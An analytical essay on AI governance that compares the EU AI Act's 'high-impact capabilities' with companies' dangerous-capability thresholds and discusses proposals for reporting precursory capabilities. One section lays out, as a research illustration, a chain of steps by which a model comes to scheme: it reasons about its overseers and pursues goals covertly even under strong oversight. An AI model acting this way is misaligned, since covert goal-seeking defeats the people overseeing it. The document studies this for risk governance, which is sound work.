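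Google DeepMind's current version keeps the threshold but calls it "exploratory", because research on manipulation as a severe risk is still at an early stage. To meet the threshold, a model must be able to change both beliefs and behaviour over the course of its interactions with people, and the result must be additional expected harm on a severe scale. A model that writes slightly better advertisements or talks a single person into a bad investment wouldn't qualify.

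Google DeepMind partly agrees with OpenAI about the nature of the risk. When setting the level of protection against model theft, it notes that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and that society has ways to defend itself. It concludes that these facts weigh against very costly security, while OpenAI, under its criteria, would use similar facts to decide whether to track the capability at all. The two companies could therefore agree on how dangerous manipulation is and still disagree on whether to have a threshold for it.

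Anthropic has no threshold for a model's ability to persuade the public. Its policy mentions manipulation mainly when discussing models that might act against their developers or users. For that risk, a developer may need evidence that its models lack the propensity "to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". This evidence is about what a model tends to do, while the Code and Google DeepMind also cover what a person could do with it. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention political persuasion or influence operations.

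OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its legal framework, though not in its Preparedness Framework. Its May 2026 document lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks it addresses, and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it, whereas it sets three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It also estimates the probability and severity of those three risks, but doesn't yet do so for manipulation.

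The document gives a clearer reason than OpenAI did in 2025. The company argues that many risks from manipulation are best addressed by monitoring how people use a model after release, rather than by testing it beforehand. This is a reasonable argument for influence operations, where the harm depends on who sends the messages, how many accounts they control and whom they reach. A test of one conversation wouldn't measure any of that. But monitoring works only while the company controls access to the model. If it publishes the model's weights (the learned values needed to run a copy), it can't see how others use their copies. A company also can't use monitoring to estimate, before release, how much harm to prepare for.

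Pistillo and Stix included persuasion and manipulation in their list of dangerous capabilities. Their list matches the EU's and Google DeepMind's categories, but not those OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework. Whether high-impact and dangerous capabilities are roughly the same therefore depends partly on whose list of dangerous capabilities one uses.

### How the Code joins the two terms

The Code of Practice connects rank and harm more closely than the Act does. Its first appendix repeats the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, then lists model features that can be sources of such risk. The law firm BCLP gives offensive cyber capabilities as an example. The list also includes CBRN capabilities and the capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

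Other capabilities on the Code's list are useful in almost any work, including operating autonomously, planning over a long period, using tools, and handling several types of input, such as text and images. Shevlane and colleagues mostly left such skills off their list. The Code includes them because it lists sources of risk, and a skill can contribute to a risk without being harmful itself.

The appendix then names the four risks that companies must always assess. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies must develop scenarios of how each risk they identify could occur in the real world.

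The Code thus requires this work of companies whose models rank among the most advanced, and defines what they look for by the harm it could cause. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter say its duties apply to the providers of "the most advanced models on the EU market". A company with a less advanced model is normally outside the chapter, even if its model is good at hacking.

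The Code fits awkwardly with the strict reading of the Act, under which a risk stops being systemic once ordinary models can also create it. The Code requires a company to assess cyber offence even if its leading model is no better at hacking than a cheap model from two years earlier. In effect, the four named risks count as connected to high-impact capabilities under the Code, and companies don't have to prove the connection for each model.

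This assumption gives Pistillo and Stix some support. Less than eight months after they posted their paper, the EU's Code named cyber offence, CBRN and harmful manipulation as risks of high-impact capabilities. But the Code treats harmful capabilities as something to look for in the most advanced models. It doesn't define high-impact capabilities as harmful, and it can't change the Act's definition.

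Google DeepMind's framework uses both terms in a similar way. It addresses severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models and describes its early warning tests as measuring "dangerous capabilities". The company defines frontier models as general models that have high-impact capabilities and that come close to or exceed its other models in general ability. Because the comparison is with Google's own models, a model could be at Google's frontier without being among the most advanced in the world, which is what the AI Act requires. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks, among other things, to decide whether a new version has improved enough to need a fresh assessment, but whether the model passes depends on the specific threats.

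Developers compare their models with other companies' models later, when deciding what safeguards they need. Google DeepMind may accept a release more readily if another company already offers a similarly capable model with weaker protections, because its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to check that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In both cases, the company's response changes but its model still meets the threshold for danger.

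### The US definition of 2023

The United States briefly had a federal definition that combined generality and harm. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, and useful in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform very well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did.

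The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically discovering flaws, and evading human control through deception. It didn't list persuading the public. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using the dangerous abilities, much as the EU disregards safeguards when it classifies a model.

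Under this definition, a large general model with no potential for serious harm would not have qualified, even if it was the most advanced in the world and so had high-impact capabilities under the AI Act. The federal definition lost its legal force when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The definitions in the current documents, as of early October 2026, compare as follows.

| Document and date | Cyber | CBRN | Persuasion and manipulation |
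|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 10 July 2025 | Names large-scale, sophisticated attacks as a risk; companies set the levels | Names attacks and accidents with all four weapon types as a risk; companies set the levels | Names harmful manipulation as a risk; companies set the levels |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025 | High: removes limits on the scale of attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws, or carries out novel attacks, by itself | High: helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. Critical: helps experts create new ones, or completes the process alone | No threshold since April 2025 |
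| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Three tiers; the upper two resemble High and Critical | Three tiers; the upper two resemble High and Critical | Includes it as exploratory, without tiers |
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | No threshold | CB-1: helps people with basic training make and deploy known weapons. CB-2: replaces scarce experts in developing new ones. Chemical and biological only | No threshold |
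| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | One threshold: enough help with attacks to add severe harm | Two thresholds, for severe harm and for significant harm | One exploratory threshold, since September 2025 |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | An attack by the model without meaningful human oversight | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Does not name it |

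## The case for treating the two as one

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to share safety information that was too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, but did not specify which information or when. Pistillo and Stix wrote their paper to fill in these details. Assuming that high-impact and dangerous capabilities are equivalent let them treat the rules companies already followed as one system.

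### One system out of many rules

Pistillo and Stix surveyed laws, voluntary agreements and companies' own policies as they stood in late 2024. These were some of them:

| Document | What companies share | When |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave | Every quarter, under a proposed rule |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has "high impact capabilities" | Within two weeks |
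| White House voluntary commitments | Reports on safety tests, including tests for "dangerous capabilities" | With each significant public release |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Test reports and information on "dangerous, intended or unintended capabilities" | Not specified |
| Anthropic's policy | Notice to the US government that a model needs stronger protections than the company's second safety level | Not specified |
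| OpenAI's framework | Scorecards showing a model's risks before and after safeguards | Not specified |

Only the AI Act's test depends on how a model ranks against others. Read literally, the Act could require a company to notify the European Commission about a model with no harmful skills, even though the company would have no dangerous capabilities to describe in its White House report. Pistillo and Stix treated the two terms as one, which allowed them to conclude that developers in both the US and the EU had to share some information about the "high-impact capabilities" they detected, although the US order never used the Act's test.

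They found the same gaps in almost all the policies. The White House commitments don't specify which dangerous capabilities to report, and the Hiroshima code doesn't specify whether companies should report a capability when they discover it or when they release the model. Information also tends to arrive late. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 but published the safety report almost three months later, on 8 August. Even the AI Act's two-week limit seemed too long to them. Because the policies had the same gaps and, they assumed, dealt with the same capabilities, they thought a single remedy could work for all of them.

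### Breaking a capability into steps

The remedy is to report the simpler skills that lead to a worrying ability. Pistillo and Stix call these precursory capabilities and describe them as "but for" skills, meaning that a model could not perform the final action without them. They took the idea from event trees, which nuclear safety engineers use to trace how a chain of events can end in an accident. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. Before that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

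Their worked example for AI is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. A shortened version of their chain runs as follows:

1. The model can reason about itself.
2. It can reason about the fact that other people can affect it.
3. It can reason that these people oversee it and may constrain it.
4. It can reason that it is less likely to achieve a goal if they discover the goal.
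5. It can achieve goals covertly.
6. It can achieve goals covertly while under strong oversight.

The steps form a gradient approaching a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Pistillo and Stix divide this gradient into zones, which they call a zoning taxonomy. They present the scheming chain as an illustration and expect a complete version to look more like a network, with several skills feeding into one another.

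This differs from the capability thresholds in company policies, which mark levels of an ability rather than the skills that make it up. Some companies had already listed a few components. Anthropic named navigating computer systems and accumulating resources among the simpler precursors to its autonomy threshold, and OpenAI had a similar list. Pistillo and Stix wanted a much fuller list, shared by all the companies.

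A "but for" skill is necessary for the final ability but doesn't guarantee it. A model being able to reason about itself is weak evidence of danger, because the same skill is useful in harmless work. Skills later in the chain leading to the final ability are stronger evidence. The chain also has to include only skills that are actually necessary. If a model could learn in training to hide its goals without ever reasoning about the people who oversee it, a regulator waiting for signs of that reasoning would get no warning.

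Under the proposal, a company would report each precursory capability when it first found the capability in internal tests, before releasing the model. If the company found that an unfinished model could achieve goals covertly, it would report this at once, even if the model failed every test under strong oversight.

The reports would go to government AI safety institutes, which have technical staff and don't compete with the companies. Most of them also have no power to punish companies, so companies have less reason to withhold bad news. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it enforces the AI Act. Pistillo and Stix suggest separating its safety experts from its enforcement staff, or protecting companies from liability for what they report. The EU already offers similar protection in cartel cases, where the first company to provide enough evidence for an investigation pays no fine.

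The institutes would protect the information more strictly as a skill came closer to a red line, classifying it if necessary, and would alert institutes in other countries that could keep the information secure. Shevlane and colleagues had worried that sharing test results could set off a race between developers, and suggested that companies withhold the details until release. Pistillo and Stix reply that a neutral institute could receive the details in confidence, which would reduce the risk of a race.

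### Asking standards bodies to write the list

In January 2025, Pistillo applied the idea to companies' safety policies. Critics had complained that these policies were vague, omitted some risks and were hard for outsiders to check. For example, OpenAI's policy at the time referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with CBRN threats, a phrase that reasonable people could interpret differently. Pistillo proposed a more detailed type of policy, "Frontier Safety Policies Plus", in which companies would replace such thresholds with a standard list of precursory capabilities.

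Standards bodies, preferably international ones such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), would write the list. They would first identify which capabilities count as high-impact and then agree on the precursors of each. By giving them the first task, Pistillo conceded that "high-impact capabilities" still lacked the definition he needed. About two months earlier, he and Stix had assumed a rough meaning for the term.

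The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparing models, so its definition gave the drafters no list of abilities to break into steps. Asking which capabilities are high-impact makes sense only if the term refers to kinds of ability, such as hacking or scheming, so Pistillo was in effect asking for a list of dangerous capabilities.

The other part of his proposal concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. If a company found one of the listed precursors and could not make a solid safety case, it would pause development or release. The company could argue, for instance, that the model cannot do the harmful thing or that adequate controls are in place, and neither argument depends on how the model ranks against others.

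Pistillo acknowledges that this may not work, citing an estimate that leading companies have less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance, and a prediction that they are unlikely to pause if they fail to do so. He suggests that companies could wait until developers have published the first safety cases before adding them to their policies, and that even imperfect cases would make the companies' reasoning easier to check.

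### Arguments that the two coincide

Neither paper defends the assumption, so the case for it has to come from other sources. When deciding who should share information, it would be enough to show that the most advanced models are usually the ones with harmful abilities, even if "high-impact" and "dangerous" don't mean the same thing.

The AI Act gives some support for treating the two as one. The list of harms in its Recital 110 overlaps with Pistillo and Stix's, and the recital says that "international approaches" have identified the need to watch for many of these harms. So the lawmakers seem to have drawn on the same international discussion as the safety researchers.

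The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) came even closer to Pistillo and Stix's list. The Code requires companies to always assess four risks. Three match the examples in Pistillo and Stix's footnote, and the fourth is loss of control, which could result from the scheming in their worked example.

Recital 110 also states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". This gives lawmakers a reason to start with the most capable models. But the recital lists other factors that affect risk, including a model's access to tools, how the developer releases it and whether users can remove its safeguards. Two equally capable models could therefore pose quite different risks.

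A defender can also argue that broad ability contributes to specific harmful abilities. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) describes high-impact capabilities as strongly correlated with the potential for new and possibly harmful behaviour, such as advanced deception. But he rejects treating high-impact and dangerous capabilities as the same thing, warning that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. In his view, a model that falls short of the leaders on general benchmarks could still help someone carry out a cyber attack.

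Precursory capabilities may explain the correlation, although Pistillo and Stix don't use them to defend their assumption. The early steps in the scheming chain are general skills, such as reasoning about oneself and about other people. When developers improve general reasoning to make models more useful, they also supply the early steps of many harmful chains. The most advanced models would then usually have the most precursors. This argument is weaker for the later steps, which are more specialised. A less advanced model with specialised training may be better at those steps than a more advanced model without it.

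A more practical argument is early warning. Apollo Research expects a list of precursors to give governments a clearer view of AI progress and more time to prepare. This reasoning can be extended to the choice of models. Before anyone has run the harmful-skill tests, regulators may know which models are the most advanced but not which would fail. If they treat the most advanced models as dangerous until tests suggest otherwise, a mistake leads to some unnecessary testing and paperwork, which could be much less harmful than a mistake made while waiting for proof of danger.

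Suppose a full set of weapons tests takes an expert team a month per model, and there are 60 models on the market. The team could test the five most advanced models in five months but would need five years to test them all. Vanschoren similarly recommends costly safety tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. The second condition brings in models that a ranking would miss. His approach also requires keeping the two terms separate, because it uses rank to choose which models to test and the tests to find out whether those models are dangerous.

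Early warning before release has limits too. Recital 111 of the European Commission's text says that people may better understand a model's full range of capabilities after it reaches the market. A company can report only the precursors it has found, and some may be found only when thousands of users try things its testers did not.

### Whether experts could agree on a list

Pistillo himself reports the main objection to a standard list of precursors. Researchers understand AI capabilities poorly, and new ones appear quickly, so any list would be inaccurate and incomplete. Experts might never agree on which skills lead to catastrophe, or might agree too late. ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard. It might be easier for companies to agree on a clearer meaning for a phrase such as "meaningfully improved assistance" than to break every CBRN capability into its causes.

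He replies that experts could begin with the parts they agree on, and that trying to write the list would itself help them understand how harm might occur. Companies could also move faster than ISO by working through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and formal standards bodies could build on the result. He cites SERT as a precedent. An industry consortium developed this test to rate the energy efficiency of computer servers, and it later became part of an ISO standard.

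The reply is a better answer to the slowness of standards bodies than to the lack of understanding. Engineers can measure a server's electricity use directly, but nobody can inspect a model and identify the steps between reasoning about other people and scheming against them. A partial list would also be least complete where experts disagree most, which may be where early warning matters most. Pistillo uses OpenAI's framework as an example of how quickly a list can become outdated. When OpenAI published it in December 2023, GPT-4 was the latest model available to the public. Within about a year, OpenAI had released or announced much more capable models, and researchers were reporting scheming, which the framework did not cover.

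The objection also shows that a definition based on "the most advanced models" can stay the same when better models appear, but experts would have to keep revising one that lists harmful abilities and their precursors.

### The proposal without the assumption

Most of the proposal works without assuming that high-impact and dangerous capabilities are the same. In the zoning taxonomy, the red lines mark unacceptable risk and the worked example is a harmful ability. Replacing "high-impact" with "dangerous" throughout would leave the chains, zones and reporting arrangements unchanged. This version would also fit the promise in the Seoul commitments that Pistillo and Stix wanted to make more specific, since companies committed to assess risks and set thresholds for them, not to rank their models.

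Their survey needs more correction. The gaps in the voluntary agreements remain, because they come from the wording of each document. They objected that notice under the AI Act would come too late, but in practice it can be due before the model exists. A better objection is that the notice contains almost nothing about what the model can do.

Without the assumption, the proposal also loses much of its legal backing, because the AI Act's duty to notify doesn't cover harmful skills or their precursors. The US order, which is no longer in force, came closer to covering them because it included the results of red-team tests. Pistillo and Stix's reporting system would therefore depend mainly on voluntary commitments.

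The European Commission's Code now provides some early warning. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at set points during a model's development, for example after a certain amount of training compute, and to investigate further if the results call for it. For each risk that they divide into tiers, they must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework containing these estimates within five business days of confirming it.

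These estimates are forecasts of risk levels, and a company could make them without a causal chain of precursors or the equivalence assumption. Participants at a meeting of the Code's signatories discussed combining different companies' forecasts into a single industry estimate, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

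## The case for keeping the two apart

The AI Act compares a model with other models, while companies' safety policies compare it with what someone would need to cause severe harm. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same model, even when every measurement is accurate. This is the simplest objection to Pistillo and Stix's assumption, and it doesn't depend on evidence about how AI models work.

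### A falling rank and an unchanged skill

Suppose testers score general ability and a harmful skill, such as hacking, on separate scales from 0 to 100. Experts agree that a hacking score of 55 is enough for severe harm. A company releases Model A, which has a hacking score of 60 and a general score of 50, the highest in the world at the time. Over the next two years, other companies release better models that raise the highest general score to 90.

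| | At release | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Best general score of any model | 50 | 90 |
| Model A's general score | 50 | 50 |
| Model A's hacking score | 60 | 60 |
| Hacking score needed for severe harm | 55 | 55 |
| Does Model A have high-impact capabilities? | Yes | No |
| Does Model A have a dangerous capability? | Yes | Yes |

When a competitor releases a better model, Model A stops being high-impact but becomes no safer, because the new model doesn't repair the software flaws that Model A can exploit. Anyone who could have used Model A for a severe attack on the day it was released can still do so. If software companies repaired those flaws, the score needed for severe harm might rise above 60, and Model A would no longer be dangerous under a definition based on harm.

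The two definitions would cover different models even if general ability predicted harmful skill perfectly. Suppose every model's hacking score is ten points higher than its general score, as Model A's is. Every model with a general score of at least 45 can then cause severe harm, but after two years only those at or near 90 are high-impact. Models between those scores are dangerous but not high-impact, and that range widens each time the best model improves. A regulator could use the correlation to find dangerous models, but only with a fixed threshold at a general score of 45.

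*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, by Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, objects to the Act's definition partly for this reason. It also points out that if progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are "the most advanced". If twelve models score between 87 and 90, the Act doesn't specify how close to 90 a model has to be to count as one of them.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, a platform or search engine takes on extra duties once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU. The threshold measures size rather than harm, but it is fixed, so a platform doesn't lose its status when a larger rival appears.

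The AI Act partly avoids the problem by presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is high-impact. Model A's training compute stays the same when its rivals improve, so the presumption continues to apply. Article 52 lets a company contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but the article has no procedure for a model that was among the best then and later fell behind.

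The definition can drop a model that is still dangerous. The presumption has the opposite problem, because more and more models pass its fixed threshold and it can therefore include models that were never dangerous. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

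A defender of the assumption could reply that Pistillo and Stix wrote "roughly equal", which allows for exceptions. They were also writing about what companies should report before releasing a model. Model A was the best in the world before its release, so a reporting rule based on rank would have covered it, and its later fall in the rankings would matter less.

This reply works only for models that were once at the top. Suppose a small company releases Model B in the second year, with a general score of 60 and a hacking score of 70. Model B is better at hacking than Model A but has never been high-impact. If there are five leading models, the two terms still cover roughly the same models when there are one or two like Model B, but not when there are forty. The number of models like Model B is likely to grow the longer the best models have had a harmful skill, because smaller companies have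 had more time to catch up.

### High capability and high risk

Vanschoren warns that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, partly because general benchmarks don't measure many harmful abilities directly. A test of general reasoning might not reveal that a model can put together dangerous biological information, but a test designed for that purpose could. He therefore wants experts such as biologists and cybersecurity specialists to help write the tests.

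Averages can also hide a specialised skill. Suppose a benchmark covers ten subjects and the model with the highest average scores 85 in each. Another model scores 95 in network security and 55 in each of the other nine, for an average of 59. Its average is 26 points lower, even though it scores 10 points higher in the subject that matters most to an attacker.

Vanschoren also argues that general benchmarks don't measure propensities. A model with a modest general score might readily help with a cyber attack, while a stronger one refuses. He describes safety benchmarks as a "propensity filter" that can identify models that would help, whatever their general ability. AI Luminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, uses prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable behaviour in 12 categories. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10%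 of the time.

His other reasons are the setting in which a model is used and how many people use it. A mediocre model with powerful tools and little human oversight might be riskier than a better model with no such tools and more oversight.

Only the point about specialised abilities counts directly against treating high-impact and dangerous capabilities as the same. Vanschoren's points about propensity, setting and scale show that capability alone doesn't determine risk, but this is as true of dangerous capabilities as of high-impact ones. For example, a model that could design a weapon but always refused to would have a dangerous capability without the propensity to use it.

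The AI Luminate result has the same limitation. A model can fail the test by agreeing to explain how to make a nerve agent, even if its explanation is wrong. The overall failure rate also doesn't show whether the models that failed were weak or strong in general.

Vanschoren presents the weaker but dangerous model as a possibility and doesn't identify a real one. He also admits that many safety benchmarks are at an early stage. He cites a survey of 144 safety benchmarks and notes that many benchmarks cover only very specific problems and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

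For loss of control, one of the measures he lists is the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete without help in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This is closer to a measure of general ability than of a particular harmful skill, so for this risk at least, a ranking by general ability and a test for danger might select many of the same models.

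Vanschoren's proposal for testing models in tiers also relies on general ability more than his criticism suggests. A model with low general scores and no warning signs in quick tests for manipulation and loss of control would usually be exempt from further safety tests, because its limited abilities "would likely limit" the widespread harm it could do. He thus expects general scores to be a useful first filter, but he would have regulators classify models using both general capabilities and safety tests.

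Defenders can reply that the AI Act already has a second route, designation by the Commission, for models that fall short of the leaders. Under Article 52(1), the Commission can also designate a model if it learns that the model presents systemic risks and nobody has notified the Commission about it.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* applies the second route to a specialised biological model trained with less compute than the threshold. It bases its argument on the model's potential to help with steps towards a biological weapon, so it treats a harmful skill as evidence of high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and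 work through long tasks).

The second route brings the set of regulated models closer to the set of dangerous ones, but it is also evidence that the terms differ. Lawmakers would have had less need for it if they had expected every model of concern to have high-impact capabilities. Reach and scalability also have little to do with harmful skill. If a model has few users and is unusually good at hacking but ordinary at everything else, the Commission would have to argue that this one skill makes its capabilities "equivalent" to those of the leading models.

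The Commission would also have to find out about the model. Pistillo and Stix themselves observed that a company whose general-purpose model is outside the systemic-risk class only has to keep its test results up to date and hand them over on request. The Commission seems unlikely to clarify the criteria for designation soon, though it can still designate models under the existing ones. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note seen by the news service MLex gave further rules on systemic-risk criteria a low priority for the year.

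### Necessary but not sufficient

The legal argument concerns whether high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. Article 51(1) classifies a model if it meets "any of the following conditions", and point (a) is that it has high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues accept that this wording seems to make such capabilities sufficient. They reject that reading after considering the purpose of the rules and how the articles fit together:

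1. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.
2. If these capabilities were enough, Article 51 would cover every leading model, including one that posed no systemic risk, perhaps because it had near-perfect guardrails.
3. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately. The risk must be significant, specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale across the value chain.
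4. A model should therefore belong to the class only if it also presents a risk that meets this definition.

On this reading, high-impact capabilities are "necessary but not sufficient" for systemic risk.

The plain wording of Article 51(1)(a) counts against keeping the two apart. A model "shall" be classified as having systemic risk if it meets any one condition, and point (a) doesn't mention harm or refer to the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Recital 111 likewise states that a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on legal responsibility for harm from advanced AI, follows this wording and treats either high-impact capabilities or designation by the Commission as enough for classification.

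Guardrails are also a weak example, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class. Article 52(2) better supports Hacker and colleagues' argument, because it lets a company show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities.

Article 52 requires the company to prove that its model presents no systemic risk. Suppose two companies release equally capable models that are among the best in the world. One sends the Commission strong evidence that its model presents no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts it. The other sends no evidence, so its model stays in the systemic-risk class, although nobody has shown that it is riskier than the first. High-impact capabilities are therefore sufficient for classification unless the company proves otherwise. Article 51(1)(a), read alone, would make them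 sufficient without that exception. The argument of Hacker and colleagues would suggest that the Commission must first establish a systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require this.

A model also may not always need high-impact capabilities to be classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model for having an equivalent "impact", and Recital 111 mentions significant impact on the internal market due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. A widely used model of middling ability could therefore be classified this way. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which such a model lacks, so its risks wouldn't fit the Act's definition.

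### What "specific to" requires

Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings of "specific to high-impact capabilities". If it refers to a whole category of risk, such as help with cyber attacks, hardly any risk qualifies, because older models can give some help too. If it only means that the leading models have the relevant ability, almost any risk qualifies, including errors in ordinary text. They would prefer a broad reading like this, but conclude that the law supports a third, narrower one, under which the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.

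Suppose older models create a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost €10 billion, and the leading models create a 6% chance. The expected cost is €200 million a year for the older models and €600 million for the leading ones, and that difference could make the risk systemic. If cheaper models later reach 6%, the difference disappears and the risk is no longer specific to the leading models. The expected cost from the leading models is still €600 million a year, and more people can now use a model that creates the same risk.

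Hacker and colleagues consider this result a mistake in the Act. They would define systemic risk by the harm alone and decide separately which companies should have extra duties. Lawmakers could still limit those duties to large companies, or to models above a certain level of compute or ability, to spare small firms or focus enforcement where it matters most. Such a limit wouldn't imply that other models are safe.

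Their examples of harm from less advanced models include image generators used to make fake nude pictures, and older AI systems that fail repeatedly in banks. These examples show that serious harm doesn't require a leading model. They are weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities as Pistillo and Stix meant the term, since neither involves weapons, hacking or mass persuasion.

Both readings of Article 51 keep high-impact and dangerous capabilities apart, because neither treats harm as part of the definition of "high-impact". Hacker and colleagues read the article as requiring someone to show a risk of harm in addition to high-impact capabilities, while the plain wording allows a model to be classified without anyone showing such a risk.

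A defender of the distinction can reply that a working assumption need not be a definition, and that Pistillo and Stix called the term "high-impact capabilities" under-defined when they made theirs. Article 3(64) and the rest of the Act had been in force for more than three months by then, but the Act didn't list any abilities or set a score that a model had to reach, so their description was fair in practical terms. They also wrote several times of "high-impact and potentially dangerous" capabilities, and "potentially dangerous" would be unnecessary if they had thought the two terms meant exactly the same thing.

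Pistillo and Stix could safely ignore the difference between high-impact and dangerous capabilities when they broke scheming into simpler skills, because it wouldn't have changed the result. But the difference matters to their description of the duty to notify under Article 52, because that duty depends on how a model ranks against others.

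## The view that danger depends on the actor and the setting

Some researchers argue that the harm a model can do depends on who uses it, what other resources that person has and what defences are in place. This contradicts the Model A example, which assumed that a hacking score of 55 was enough for severe harm, whoever used the model. On this view, neither "dangerous" nor "high-impact" describes a property of a model alone, since whether a model is "high-impact" also depends on which other models exist.

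### What a model adds and what is still missing

Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a clear definition in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (August 2026). An impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability, he writes, when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". He calls the danger significant if the model lets more people cause the harm, or lets them cause it much faster, more reliably, on a larger scale or with less chance of discovery. The article is introductory and reports no new experiments.

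Musheno pictures a harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder leading up to it. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is for that actor to achieve, not how bad it would be. Few actors start at the bottom of the ladder, since a criminal group may already have money and staff, and a laboratory has equipment and trained people. AI can add rungs by supplying information, writing code or working out why an attempt failed. The risk depends on the gap that remains. A model can write propaganda for someone who has no audience, or explain uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges, but both are still far from achieving the harmful outcome.

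A score on a test of biology or hacking doesn't measure this gap. Musheno wants testers to specify the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has. Testers would then record which bottleneck the model removes, which obstacles remain, and whether the same skill helps defenders.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives an older and more detailed academic version of this argument. It examines open models, whose weights anyone can download, and defines marginal risk as the extra risk of misuse that such a model creates beyond closed models or existing technology, such as web search. If a model accurately describes a dangerous pathogen but the same description is on Wikipedia, the model adds little risk.

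Their framework has six steps. They applied it to automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for security flaws:

1. Identify the threat. The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers need only one flaw, and they have long used automated tools to find it.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own systems, and companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report flaws.
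4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Language models can improve the defenders' tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

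They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models made such images much easier for non-experts to create and the defences were weak. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. Those six could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

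The conclusion about cyber attacks is more than two years old, and its last assumption looks much less likely to hold. Musheno cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. The framework can accommodate this change because it requires the assumption to be stated openly, but anyone who cites the 2024 result today needs to repeat its steps.

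The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted the same idea in voluntary guidelines for developers. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes in the latest version, a second public draft from January 2025. According to that draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), misuse risks are "not a function of the model alone" and also depend on attackers' motives and resources, the products that contain the model and society's defences.

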